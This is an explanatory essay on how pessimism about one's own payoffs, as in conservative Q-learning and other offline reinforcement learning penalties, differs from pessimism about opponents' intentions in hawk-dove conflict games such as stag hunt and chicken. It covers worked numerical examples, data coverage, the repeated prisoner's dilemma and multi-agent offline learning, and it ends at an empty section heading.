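# Pessimism about one's own payoffs and pessimism about other agents' intentions

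## Two kinds of pessimism and a simple conflict game

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a government or a computer program. It is pessimistic when it acts on estimates worse than its best guess. Own-value pessimism means estimating the payoffs of one's own actions below the best guess, usually by more when there is less evidence. Intention pessimism means giving extra weight, or all the weight, to the possibility that other agents will act in the way that is worst for oneself. For example, a government with troops near a disputed border shows own-value pessimism if it doubts its generals' forecast of an easy advance, and intention pessimism if it plans on the assumption that the neighbour will advance first.

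Own-value pessimism doesn't always hold an agent back from aggression, and intention pessimism doesn't always push it towards striking first. A game with two players and two actions is enough to show why. The definitions start with machine learning, where own-value pessimism has its most exact form.

### Action values and learning from records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, uses rewards to learn how to act. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate action values, or Q-values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent expects from taking action a in situation s and following its policy afterwards. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is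 the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knew the action values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each situation.

Most programs get their estimates by trying things out. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new trials. Jiang and Xie want this because patients, students and customers are hard to simulate, and a program that experiments on real ones can do harm before it has learned much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes the policy under study from the behaviour policy, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the recorded data. In a hospital, the behaviour policy would be the doctors' past prescribing. Learning from such data depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well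 the data represent an action or a combination of several agents' actions. If the doctors never prescribed a drug, the records contain nothing about its effects.

Action-value estimates tend to be too high because the highest of several noisy estimates is probably one that noise has pushed up. Q-learning, a classic method, relies on such a maximum when it moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the next situation. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this "maximization bias" and describes a feedback loop in which inflated values spread backwards into the estimates for earlier actions. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates that fit this picture, though the difference is between upper bounds and need not appear in every run. The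 bias favours whichever action has the largest upward errors, so it favours aggression only in some cases, such as when the record contains few attacks and those happened to go well. Human overconfidence favours aggression more directly. According to *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a 2011 simulation study of war, historians and political scientists have long noted that leaders exaggerate their chances of success, and so expect to lose less and gain more from war. If inflated estimates lead to fights, lowering the estimates seems to be the remedy.

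Researchers in offline learning deliberately lower an agent's payoff estimates, for reasons unrelated to conflict. Suppose the records show a thousand trials of one action, with an average reward of 5, and two trials of another, with an average of 7. The higher average may well be due to chance. Jiang and Xie describe a method that puts a confidence interval around each average and chooses the action whose interval has the highest lower bound. If the intervals run from 4.9 to 5.1 and from 1 to 13, the agent chooses the first action. As long as the intervals contain the true averages, the agent's loss compared with the best action is at most the difference between the best action's true average and its lower bound. An agent that ranks actions by their raw averages has no such guarantee, because one bad estimate for any action can mislead it.

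An online learner inflates uncertain values so that it will try those actions and learn more about them, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An offline learner cannot try actions, so it subtracts a penalty proportional to its uncertainty. As a result, it avoids actions that its data covers poorly, even when they are excellent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version of Q-learning with such a penalty in every update. The size of the penalty depends on the evidence about an action. It requires no assumption about anyone's motives, and a learner can apply it in a world with no other agents.

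### Assuming the worst of others

Intention pessimism is a familiar idea in the study of international politics. Realists treat states as self-interested actors with no authority above them. *Dueling Realisms* (Brooks, 1997) divides realists by how they think states respond to danger. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer hold that states act on the mere possibility of attack. The realists Brooks calls "postclassical" think states consider how probable an attack is, and may accept slightly weaker defences in exchange for a much stronger economy.

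Brooks finds three arguments for the worst-case view in neorealist writing. First, war can destroy a state, so any lapse may be fatal. Second, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and benign intentions can turn hostile. Third, only a state's own defences offer real assurance. Brooks accepts all three as reasons for caution but denies that they compel a rational state to ignore probabilities. Neorealist theory has to assume that separately, and on Brooks's reading most of its explanations depend on the assumption. Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, adds the practical objection that arming as if the worst were true is expensive and can threaten others.

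The extreme version of pessimism is a rule that decision theorists call maximin, under which an agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin uses no probabilities. The usual alternative is to maximize expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability. An agent can also be pessimistic to a lesser degree, by acting on a higher probability of hostility than its evidence supports.

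### The payoffs and the one-player rule

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses a game in which two players simultaneously choose either hawk, the aggressive action, or dove, the peaceful one. Hawk might be an act of war, an arms purchase, or a hard line in negotiations. The table gives one player's payoffs; the other player's table has the same form.

| Own action | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
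|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −c | m − c |
| Dove | −d | 0 |

Each player's payoff is zero if both play dove. Playing hawk reduces a player's payoff by c whatever the other side does. A hawk gains m (µ in the original) by catching a dove off guard, and a dove who meets a hawk loses d. Both m and d are positive, so each player always prefers the other to play dove. In *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), also by Baliga and Sjöström, d stands for fear and m for greed.

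Now let p be the probability that the other player is a hawk. Playing hawk earns −c with probability p and m − c with probability 1 − p, which comes to m(1 − p) − c. Playing dove earns −d with probability p and otherwise nothing, which comes to −pd. Subtracting the value of dove from the value of hawk leaves

m − c + p(d − m).

A player who maximises expected value therefore plays hawk if the cost of aggression, c, is below m + p(d − m). This threshold changes linearly with p, from m when the other side is certainly a dove to d when it is certainly a hawk.

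If d is larger than m, the break-even cost rises with p, and the game has strategic complements, meaning that expecting aggression makes one's own aggression more attractive. If d is smaller than m, the break-even cost falls as p rises. Expecting aggression then makes one's own aggression less attractive, so the game has strategic substitutes.

Beliefs about the opponent matter only to players whose cost c lies between m and d. If c is below both, hawk is better whatever the opponent does, and if c is above both, dove is better. Baliga and Sjöström call these players dominant strategy hawks and dominant strategy doves.

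Whichever action a player picks, the player does worse if the other side plays hawk (−c is below m − c, and −d is below 0). Maximin therefore gives the same choice as the expected-value rule with p set to 1, which is to play hawk if c is below d. Intention pessimism therefore cannot change what the two dominant types do. It pushes the types in between towards hawk under strategic complements and towards dove under strategic substitutes.

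### Two examples

The game is published, but the numbers below are made up for illustration. Both examples use c = 3 and p = 0.2, so the penalty for aggression is the same in each and the other side is probably peaceful.

The first case, m = 2 and d = 6, is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, but goes for the hare if the other might not. Dove corresponds to hunting the stag, because mutual peace is the best outcome for both players and being the only peaceful one is the worst. Hawk has an expected value of −3 + 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 and dove has one of −0.2 × 6 = −1.2, so a player who weighs probabilities chooses dove by a narrow margin. Hawk's worst outcome is −3 and dove's is −6, so a maximin player chooses hawk.

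Swapping the two numbers, so that m = 6 and d = 2, gives the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse than swerving. Hawk has an expected value of −3 + 0.8 × 6 = 1.8 and dove has one of −0.4, so a player who maximizes expected value attacks. The worst outcomes are −3 for hawk and −2 for dove, so a maximin player backs down.

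| | Stag hunt (m = 2, d = 6) | Chicken (m = 6, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of hawk | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Expected value of dove | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Choice by expected value | Dove | Hawk |
| Worst outcome of hawk | −3 | −3 |
| Worst outcome of dove | −6 | −2 |
| Choice by maximin | Hawk | Dove |

The same suspicion thus leads a player to attack in the stag hunt and retreat in chicken, and milder suspicion pushes in the same directions. In the stag hunt, a player switches to attacking when p rises above 0.25, so one who treats a 20 per cent risk as a 30 per cent one attacks (−1.6 for hawk against −1.8 for dove). In chicken, a player switches to retreating only when p rises above 0.75. The amount of pessimism needed to change a decision depends on the payoffs, so stag hunts need not be fragile.

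The attack in the stag hunt is preemption: attacking because one expects to be attacked. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish a preemptive war from a preventive one, which a state starts because it fears a gradual shift in the balance of power. Preemption makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage, or at least seems to. The player who preempts may be what they call a security-seeker, someone who would rather have the status quo than a war. (The rule above takes p as given. When both sides reason this way, each one's fear can raise the other's.)

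*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, which Jervis had used as an example. The writer considered three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent money for nothing but would be no worse off than before. The writer concluded that Britain should build. The memorandum leaves out the fourth case, in which neither side builds or spends anything. This is the dove–dove cell, whose payoff is the main argument for restraint in a stag hunt. Leaving it out has much the same effect as setting p close to 1.

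*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) illustrates chicken with two countries that could each send soldiers into a disputed territory. If only one sends soldiers, it takes control with little loss. If both do, war could easily follow, and the territory may not be worth that risk. In this game, a country that expects the other to send soldiers keeps its own at home.

### Which game a conflict resembles

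Intention pessimism has opposite effects in the two games, so its effect in a real conflict depends on which game the conflict resembles. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), another paper by Baliga and Sjöström, uses a bargaining game to derive when each case applies. Actions are strategic complements, as in the stag hunt, if conflict does little damage and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, as in chicken. In this model, weapons that favour a surprise attack move a dispute towards the stag hunt, and the prospect of a very destructive war moves it towards chicken.

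The sign of d − m is harder to determine from the historical record. Baliga quotes Joseph Nye's contrast between the First World War, an unwanted spiral of hostility, and the Second, a failure to deter planned aggression. But *Causes of War* also cites Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany had aims of expansion in both wars, in which case the stag hunt is a poor description of 1914. The two sides of a conflict may also be in different positions, which a game with the same d and m for both players cannot represent. In a study of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that Baliga and Sjöström cite, Jaeger and Paserman found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had either no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly a deterrent one.

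### Deductions from one's own payoffs

Own-value pessimism enters the game at a different point. It leaves p alone and takes something off the estimated value of each action. Let a be the deduction from hawk and b the deduction from dove. The player now chooses hawk if c is below

m + p(d − m) − (a − b).

Only the difference a − b can change the choice. In the stag hunt, subtracting 1 from both actions' values changes them from −1.4 and −1.2 to −2.4 and −2.2, and the player still prefers dove. The same would be true if we subtracted 100. An agent that is equally pessimistic about all its actions therefore behaves exactly like one that is not pessimistic.

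An unequal deduction favors the action that loses less. In chicken, hawk is worth 2.2 more than dove. If the player takes 3 off hawk and 0.5 off dove, the values become −1.2 and −0.9, so the player chooses dove. People hope own-value pessimism will produce this kind of restraint, which counters the overconfidence described earlier. In the stag hunt, an overconfident leader who puts the cost of aggression at 2.7 instead of 3 will attack, because 2.7 is below the break-even cost of 2.8. Deducting more than 0.1 from hawk alone would cancel the mistake.

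The larger deduction can just as easily apply to dove. In the stag hunt, dove leads by only 0.2. Subtracting 0.5 from hawk and 1 from dove leaves −1.9 and −2.2, so a player who would have played dove attacks instead. The opponent has not changed and the player is no more suspicious of them, but dove's payoff now seems more doubtful than hawk's.

The direction of this effect does not depend on the sign of d − m, which determines the direction of intention pessimism. Own-value pessimism can also affect players whose cost is not between m and d. A large enough deduction from the payoff to hawk can make even a dominant strategy hawk choose dove, which no belief about the opponent could do.

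The effect of pessimism therefore depends on which action gets the larger deduction. In offline learning, that depends largely on the data, because the methods tend to penalise actions that the data cover poorly. If the behaviour policy was mostly peaceful, the data contain few examples of hawk, so a exceeds b. If the data come from a long war, they may contain few examples of dove, in which case b exceeds a.

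## Conservative Q-learning: lower values for actions missing from the data

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, trains a program from records and lowers its estimates of the value of actions that rarely appear in them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to stop programs from choosing actions that look good only because nobody has tried them. They developed it with simulated robots and video games in mind, but the same penalty would apply to a program that learned to choose between hawk and dove from records of past conflicts.

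### Why untried actions look good

The target of each Q-learning update is a reward plus the highest estimated value in the next situation. The records contain the reward and the next situation, but the highest value may belong to an action that nobody took there. That value is then only a neural network's extrapolation from other cases, and taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. A program that could act would soon try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline program can't, so the error stays in the target.

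During training the trouble comes only from missing actions. Kumar and colleagues point out that the targets never require the value of a situation that is absent from the data. (Once the program acts on its own, it can still end up in situations for which it has no records.)

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows the same error in a single decision with no later consequences. Suppose each action's rewards have a variance of 1. The average of N records then has a variance of 1/N. An average of 400 records is usually within 0.1 of the true mean, while a single record is off by more than 1 about a third of the time. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each has one record, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. A program that picks the action with the highest average therefore tends to pick actions with few records.

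Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, because the choice and the error come from the same data. They distinguish it from the loss that occurs when the data cover the best policy poorly. No method can avoid that loss, but a suitable penalty removes the spurious correlation.

### How CQL lowers the estimates

An ordinary Q-learner adjusts its estimates to bring them close to their targets. CQL adds two terms to this objective and looks for the Q that minimises

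α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²].

Here E stands for an average and y for the target. The squared term is the ordinary Q-learning loss. The average marked μ takes its situations from the data but draws its actions from a distribution μ, which the algorithm sets to favour the actions that currently look best. Minimising the whole expression lowers the values of those actions and, because of the minus sign on the other average, raises the values of recorded actions. The number α sets the strength of both effects.

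The size of the deduction follows from a short calculation. Take one situation, let Q have a separate entry for each action, and let β(a) be the share of records in which the behaviour policy took action a. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, a) to zero gives αμ(a) − αβ(a) + β(a)(Q(s, a) − y) = 0, and therefore

Q(s, a) = y − α · (μ(a)/β(a) − 1).

The share β(a) is in the denominator because the squared term counts an action once for every record of it. The same downward push lowers a rare action's value much more than a common one's, because fewer records keep it near the target.

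Suppose a government's records are 90 per cent dove and 10 per cent hawk, μ gives each action a probability of one half, and α is 0.1. CQL lowers the value of hawk by 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.4 and raises the value of dove by about 0.04. Without the upward term, it would lower hawk by 0.5 and dove by about 0.06. The gap between the two actions changes by about 0.44 either way, and in a single decision the choice depends only on the gap. CQL includes the upward term to keep the estimates from being lower than necessary.

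If an action never appears in the data, no term in the objective opposes the downward push on its value, and the formula no longer holds. The proofs assume that every action appears in the data. In practice, training makes a limited number of updates and a neural network ties the values of different actions together, so the estimates fall a long way but not indefinitely.

Kumar and colleagues use a version that replaces the μ term with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation of the highest value. This term lowers the value of the action with the highest estimate the most, because an overestimate there would do the most harm.

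### What the guarantee covers

By the main theorem, when μ equals the policy under evaluation and α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as with dove in the example, where CQL added 0.04. A simpler version of the method, without the upward term, gives a lower bound on the value of each action, but its estimates are lower overall.

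α is "large enough" when it outweighs the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The required α therefore falls as data accumulate, and any positive α would do if the averages in the data were exact. A further theorem covers the full algorithm, in which the policy changes as the estimates change, and holds if the policy changes slowly.

Two more results from Kumar and colleagues matter for conflict. First, for large enough α, CQL overestimates the gap in value between well-recorded actions and the others. Second, the method amounts to maximising the return estimated from the data, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. This yields a guarantee that, with high probability, the new policy will do at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The guarantee is reassuring if the behaviour policy was good, but if that policy was a ruinous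 war, a new policy that does equally badly would still satisfy it.

In tests, CQL did best on data from mixed sources. On records that combined random and expert control of a simulated hopping robot, it scored 110.5 on a scale where an expert gets about 100, and the best earlier method scored 11.1. On records from a single policy, it scored roughly the same as the earlier methods. With 10 per cent of the recorded play of the video game Asterix, it scored 156, below an ordinary Q-learner's 189. As intended, CQL's estimates were lower than the returns the policies actually earned on all three tasks that the researchers checked.

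### Counting records and staying close to past behaviour

Jin and colleagues use a penalty that depends on the number of records, N, instead of their share. In the simplest case the penalty is proportional to 1/√N. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and at each step picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, as in the single-decision method described earlier.

Suppose the government whose records are 90 per cent dove and 10 per cent hawk collects a hundred times as many records in the same proportions. The confidence-bound penalty on hawk shrinks to a tenth of its size, but CQL's penalty stays the same unless someone lowers α. The theory gives a reason to lower α, but having more records doesn't by itself make the algorithm do so. In the video game tests α was fixed, and in the robot tests a separate procedure adjusted it during training.

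The guarantee resembles the one for a single decision. The loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the best policy would incur along its path. Having few records of bad actions therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee. But if peace is the best policy and the data come from a long war, the penalties on peace are large, so the guarantee permits a large loss.

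Shares are still useful because confidence bounds require a good measure of uncertainty, which is hard to get from a large neural network. Kumar and colleagues note that methods built on such measures had generally performed poorly in offline learning. CQL needs no such measure and adds only about 20 lines to an existing program.

Many older methods leave the action values alone and require the new policy to stay close to the behaviour policy, which is called behaviour regularisation. Most of these methods must first estimate the behaviour policy, which is difficult when several people or programs produced the data. CQL avoids that step, although its penalty for departing from the behaviour policy has a similar effect. A program trained either way tends to repeat what is common in its data, whether that is peace or war.

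Recent work tries to make CQL's penalty less severe. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the conservative estimates but change the target to use several recorded rewards in a row, whereas the ordinary target uses one before relying on an estimate. This reduces excessive pessimism and, they prove, yields a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data, their method consistently beat earlier methods with one-step targets. The longer target also draws the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy, so the method still depends on the data even though it is less pessimistic. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) uses the CQL penalty as one component of a method for training teams of agents on several tasks.

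### The opponent as part of the environment

In single-agent training, an opponent's moves reach the program only as rewards and changes in the situation. In the video game Pong, for instance, the program's opponent is part of its environment, just as the walls are.

In the earlier stag hunt, if the neighbour attacked in 20 per cent of the recorded rounds, the average payoff is −1.2 for dove and −1.4 for hawk. The program keeps only these averages. It has no separate estimate of how likely an attack is, so it has nothing to revise towards the worst case.

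The program can learn some of the neighbour's reactions. If attacks usually led to retaliation the following month, and the description of each situation includes the previous month's moves, the program's estimate of the value of attacking will include the harm from retaliation. But the records can't contain the neighbour's response to a policy that nobody has followed yet.

The guarantees don't cover this case, because Jin and colleagues assume that the data come from the same decision problem the program will face, so that a given action in a given situation has the same distribution of consequences as before. Whoever collected the data could have chosen the actions by any rule, even a malicious one. But if a neighbour watches the new policy and adapts to it, the assumption fails, and the lower bound applies only to the environment as it was before the neighbour adapted.

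The error can go in either direction. Suppose the program attacks because it estimates from its records that hawk earns −1.4, and the neighbour responds by attacking every time, so that hawk now earns −3. Even a cautious estimate of −1.9 would have been far too high, because the deduction allows for chance variation in the records but not for a change in the neighbour's behaviour.

Now suppose that the records come from a war in which the neighbour attacked 80 per cent of the time. The payoffs estimated from these records are −4.8 for dove and −2.6 for hawk. But a policy of always playing dove would earn −1.2 if the neighbour responded to it by attacking only 20 per cent of the time. More records of the same war would not reveal this. If few of them contain a dove move, a coverage penalty lowers the estimate for dove even further.

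### The same stag hunt with different records

This example assumes that the neighbour doesn't adapt and keeps attacking with probability 0.2, and that the averages in the data happen to be exactly right. The program deducts 2/√n from the value of an action with n records. If individual rewards have a variance of 1, that is two standard errors, a common choice for a confidence bound. The counts are invented.

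| | Mostly peaceful records | Mostly hostile records |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dove records | 400 | 16 |
| Number of hawk records | 16 | 400 |
| Dove after deduction | −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3 | −1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7 |
| Hawk after deduction | −1.4 − 0.5 = −1.9 | −1.4 − 0.1 = −1.5 |
| Choice | Dove | Hawk |

The opponent and the method are the same in both columns, so whether the program attacks depends only on coverage. With the peaceful records, own-value pessimism has the hoped-for effect of widening dove's lead from 0.2 to 0.6. With the hostile records, it makes the program attack, whereas a program without any pessimism would have chosen dove because the raw averages favour it.

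More data can correct the mistake. With 400 hawk records, 45 dove records are enough to make the program choose dove. Multiplying every count in the hostile column by 100 also works, because the deductions shrink to 0.05 for dove and 0.01 for hawk, and dove again scores higher, at −1.25 against hawk's −1.41. This multiplication does not correct CQL with a fixed α, because dove's share of the records stays at about 4 per cent. At that share, if μ is evenly split, CQL picks hawk whenever α is above roughly 0.016, no matter how many records there are.

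Coverage matters this much only because the two actions are so close in value. In the earlier game of chicken, where hawk is worth 2.2 more than dove, hawk still comes out ahead (−0.2 against −0.5) when the data contain one hawk record and 400 dove records. A penalty of this size would restrain the aggressor only if the data contained no attacks.

The deduction of 2/√n also treats both actions as equally noisy, which they are not. In the stag hunt, dove earns 0 or −6 depending on what the neighbour does, and hawk earns −1 or −3. With attacks in 20 per cent of rounds, the standard deviations are 2.4 for dove and 0.8 for hawk. Suppose the program has 100 records of each action and deducts two standard errors based on these figures. It takes 0.48 from dove and 0.16 from hawk, which leaves −1.68 and −1.56, so it attacks even though coverage is equal. (The choices in the table stay the same under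 this rule.)

So the opponent can influence own-value pessimism after all, by making payoffs hard to predict. The noise is proportional to d in dove's payoff and to m in hawk's. When coverage is equal, a penalty that accounts for noise therefore favours hawk in the stag hunt and dove in chicken, just as intention pessimism does. Unlike a fixed suspicion of the neighbour, this penalty shrinks as records accumulate.

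### Low starting values in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A program that learns by acting can be pessimistic in a simpler way, by starting with low action values. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. This is the conflict game with c below both m and d, so both players are dominant strategy hawks. If they play repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves, and cooperation may become worthwhile.

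Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the previous round. The study covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates (the probability of acting at random), and ran 100 games of a million rounds each for every combination. Learning and exploration rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. In the main simulations, every action value started at the value of permanent mutual cooperation. In a pessimistic version, every value started at zero, the payoff from mutual defection. Schaefer counted a pair of strategies as cooperative only if the players did not get stuck in mutual defection and neither was exploited more than half the time.

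The pessimistic start lowered cooperation across the range of parameters. Schaefer plots the rates but gives no overall figure for the drop. The boundary between conditions that favour cooperation and conditions that don't did not move, but cooperation rose less steeply beyond it.

The payoffs may explain this. Defecting never gives a negative payoff in these games, so an estimate for defecting that starts at zero can never fall below zero. Cooperating with a defector gives a negative payoff, so an early attempt at cooperation often lowers its estimate. After that, the programs depend on random moves to discover that mutual cooperation is better. When all the values start high, the payoff from defecting also falls short of its estimate, and the programs keep trying alternatives.

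Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a mechanism of this kind can work. Their players begin by always defecting, and their estimate of defecting's value gradually approaches the true value, which is the payoff from mutual defection forever. If their estimate for cooperating started above that payoff, it eventually exceeds the estimate for defecting, and the players try cooperating. They then learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

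The proof applies only if the starting values are optimistic within limits. If the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation, and γ is 0.6, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 2.5 and about 4.4. Schaefer's pessimistic start is exactly at the lower limit, where the proof no longer applies. But Schaefer's optimistic start is above the upper limit, and the proof also requires both players to share one table of action values. The proof therefore makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't fully account for the simulations.

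Programs that set prices show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) rescaled the action values of trained Q-learners to levels between an optimistic one, typical of collusion (sellers cooperating at customers' expense), and a pessimistic one, typical of competition. The rescaling kept the ranking of prices by value in each situation, so all versions of a program started with the same policy and differed only in how readily they would change it. Lower values led to less collusion. The researchers then let optimistic versions compete with versions halfway down the scale. In the equilibrium they report, where no player gains by switching strategy, every strategy in use came from the halfway group.

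Luo and colleagues interpret low starting values as a belief that the opponent is less likely to collude, which would turn pessimism about one's own payoffs into pessimism about the opponent's intentions. A designer could reasonably choose the values on that basis, but the program contains no estimate of what the opponent will do. It would behave the same way if its values were low because of a mistaken demand forecast.

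These results don't carry over directly to CQL, because the influence of starting values fades. Each time a program takes an action, it replaces part of its old estimate of that action's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, about half a per cent of the starting value is left after 50 tries. Low starting values have lasting effects mainly when they keep a program from trying an action.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, tested how long the effects last. They ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 200 million rounds from ten starting points, including all values at the minimum and all at the maximum. When the learning and exploration rates were both around 0.1 or higher, the starting point generally made little difference to how much time the players spent in each of the main strategies. At lower rates, the differences could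 persist for the whole run. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, but have not proved, that these differences would eventually disappear. Most of Schaefer's simulations used lower rates and far fewer rounds, so some of the lost cooperation might have returned in longer games.

A coverage penalty doesn't wear off like this. It differs between actions from the start, depending on how well the data cover them, and the program reapplies it at every update. An offline program also makes no random moves that could correct it. In the stag hunt with 400 hawk records and 16 dove records, further training on the same data would never change the program's choice of hawk.

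## Teams of agents trained on recorded play

When several agents learn as a team, the payoff to one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time. The team therefore needs values for joint actions, which are combinations of one action per agent, and most of these are missing from the records. Five agents with three actions each have 3⁵ = 243 joint actions, and ten agents have 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A thousand records can include at most 1,000 of those 59,049, even if every agent tried each of its own actions more than 300 times. Jin and Montana (2026), in *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*, call this the combinatorial coverage gap.

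Even with only two agents, the records can lack some joint actions if the agents' actions were linked. Suppose two governments each played dove in half of the recorded months, but never in the same month. The records contain many dove moves by each government but no example of mutual peace. If the game is a stag hunt, mutual peace is the best outcome for both, and a penalty on joint actions missing from the records would apply to it.

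### One penalty for the whole team

A team needs some penalty. In *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained five simulated agents on 1,000 high-reward records, using a standard team method with no penalty. The estimated values grew exponentially and the team performed poorly.

The obvious remedy is to treat the team as one large agent and apply CQL. If a policy always takes an action whose share of the records is β, the earlier formula gives a deduction of α(1/β − 1). Now suppose n agents acted independently in the records, and the policy picks an action with share β for each of them. The joint action has share βⁿ, so the deduction becomes α(1/βⁿ − 1). The table uses β = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

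| Agents | Joint share | Deduction for the joint action | Average of separate deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 102.3 | 0.1 |

Each agent in the table takes an action that it took in half of the records, so no agent is behaving unusually. Even so, with ten agents the deduction would outweigh almost any real difference in payoffs, and the team would stay close to the joint behaviour in its data.

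### Separate learners with a better search

One way to avoid the growth is to give each agent its own estimates, based only on what that agent saw and did. *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this with CQL. Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, just as the program in the stag hunt treated its neighbour, so it makes its estimates as if its teammates will keep behaving as they did in the records.

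Performance still suffered as the team grew. In a task called Spread, where agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding, CQL improved on the behaviour policy far less with five agents than with one. This decline disappeared when each agent had its own landmark and its own reward, so adding agents did harm only when they had to coordinate.

Pan and colleagues attribute the problem to how each agent searches for better actions. The actions are continuous, such as the strength of a push, and the agent improves its policy in small steps that raise the estimated value. The policy can get stuck on a minor peak in estimated value, and one stuck agent can spoil the whole team's result. Taking larger steps and more of them did not solve the problem. Their method, OMAR, draws a batch of candidate actions at random, shifts the next batch towards the candidates with high estimated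 values, and repeats this a few times. It then pulls the policy towards the best candidate found.

OMAR keeps CQL's penalty but searches better for actions with high pessimistic estimates. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it raised the score from 24.0 to 34.4 for three agents trained on random behaviour in cooperative navigation, a task much like Spread. With medium-quality data, it raised the score from 50.4 to 80.4 on a simulated running robot whose joints are controlled by different agents. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, its average gain over CQL was 76.7 per cent. But a better search can't correct an estimate that is wrong because the teammates have changed since the data were collected.

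### A separate penalty for each agent

Shao and colleagues keep a shared value for joint actions and divide up the penalty instead. For each agent, their method, CFCQL, lowers the value of joint actions in which that agent does something new while its teammates repeat their recorded moves. It then takes a weighted average of these penalties, usually with more weight on the agents whose policies have moved furthest from the data.

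If several agents depart from the data at once, the deduction is the average of their separate deductions, as in the last column of the table. Shao and colleagues prove that CQL's main guarantee, a lower bound on the value of the policy as a whole, still holds for the team. They also bound how far each method could fall short of the best policy. Apart from sampling error, this second bound is proportional to 1/εⁿ − 1 for the joint penalty and 1/ε − 1 for CFCQL, where n is the number of agents and ε is the smallest share that any agent's action has in the data. With ε = 0.1 and five agents, these factors are 99,999 and 9. Both bounds describe worst cases, so real losses can be much smaller.

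In a test where agents had to space themselves evenly along a line, the joint penalty did much worse as the researchers added agents, while CFCQL stayed roughly level. In a StarCraft II battle of five soldiers against six, CFCQL trained on expert data won 84 per cent of battles, OMAR 33 per cent and the joint penalty 1 per cent. Simply copying the recorded play won 82 per cent, so CFCQL's main achievement there was to avoid doing worse than copying. With data of mixed quality, CFCQL won 76 per cent and copying only 21 per cent, although two methods that favour the better moves when copying did as well as CFCQL.

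When CFCQL computes a penalty, it assumes that teammates act as they did in the records, but when it estimates the value of the next situation, it assumes that they follow their new policies. For continuous actions, each agent also improves its policy by looking for the best response to its teammates' recorded moves. For discrete actions, the method builds on a team algorithm that assumes the best joint action consists of each agent's individually best action. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't solve tasks where this is false. All the agents share one reward, so none of them has a reason to work against the others.

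### Changing a few agents' actions at a time

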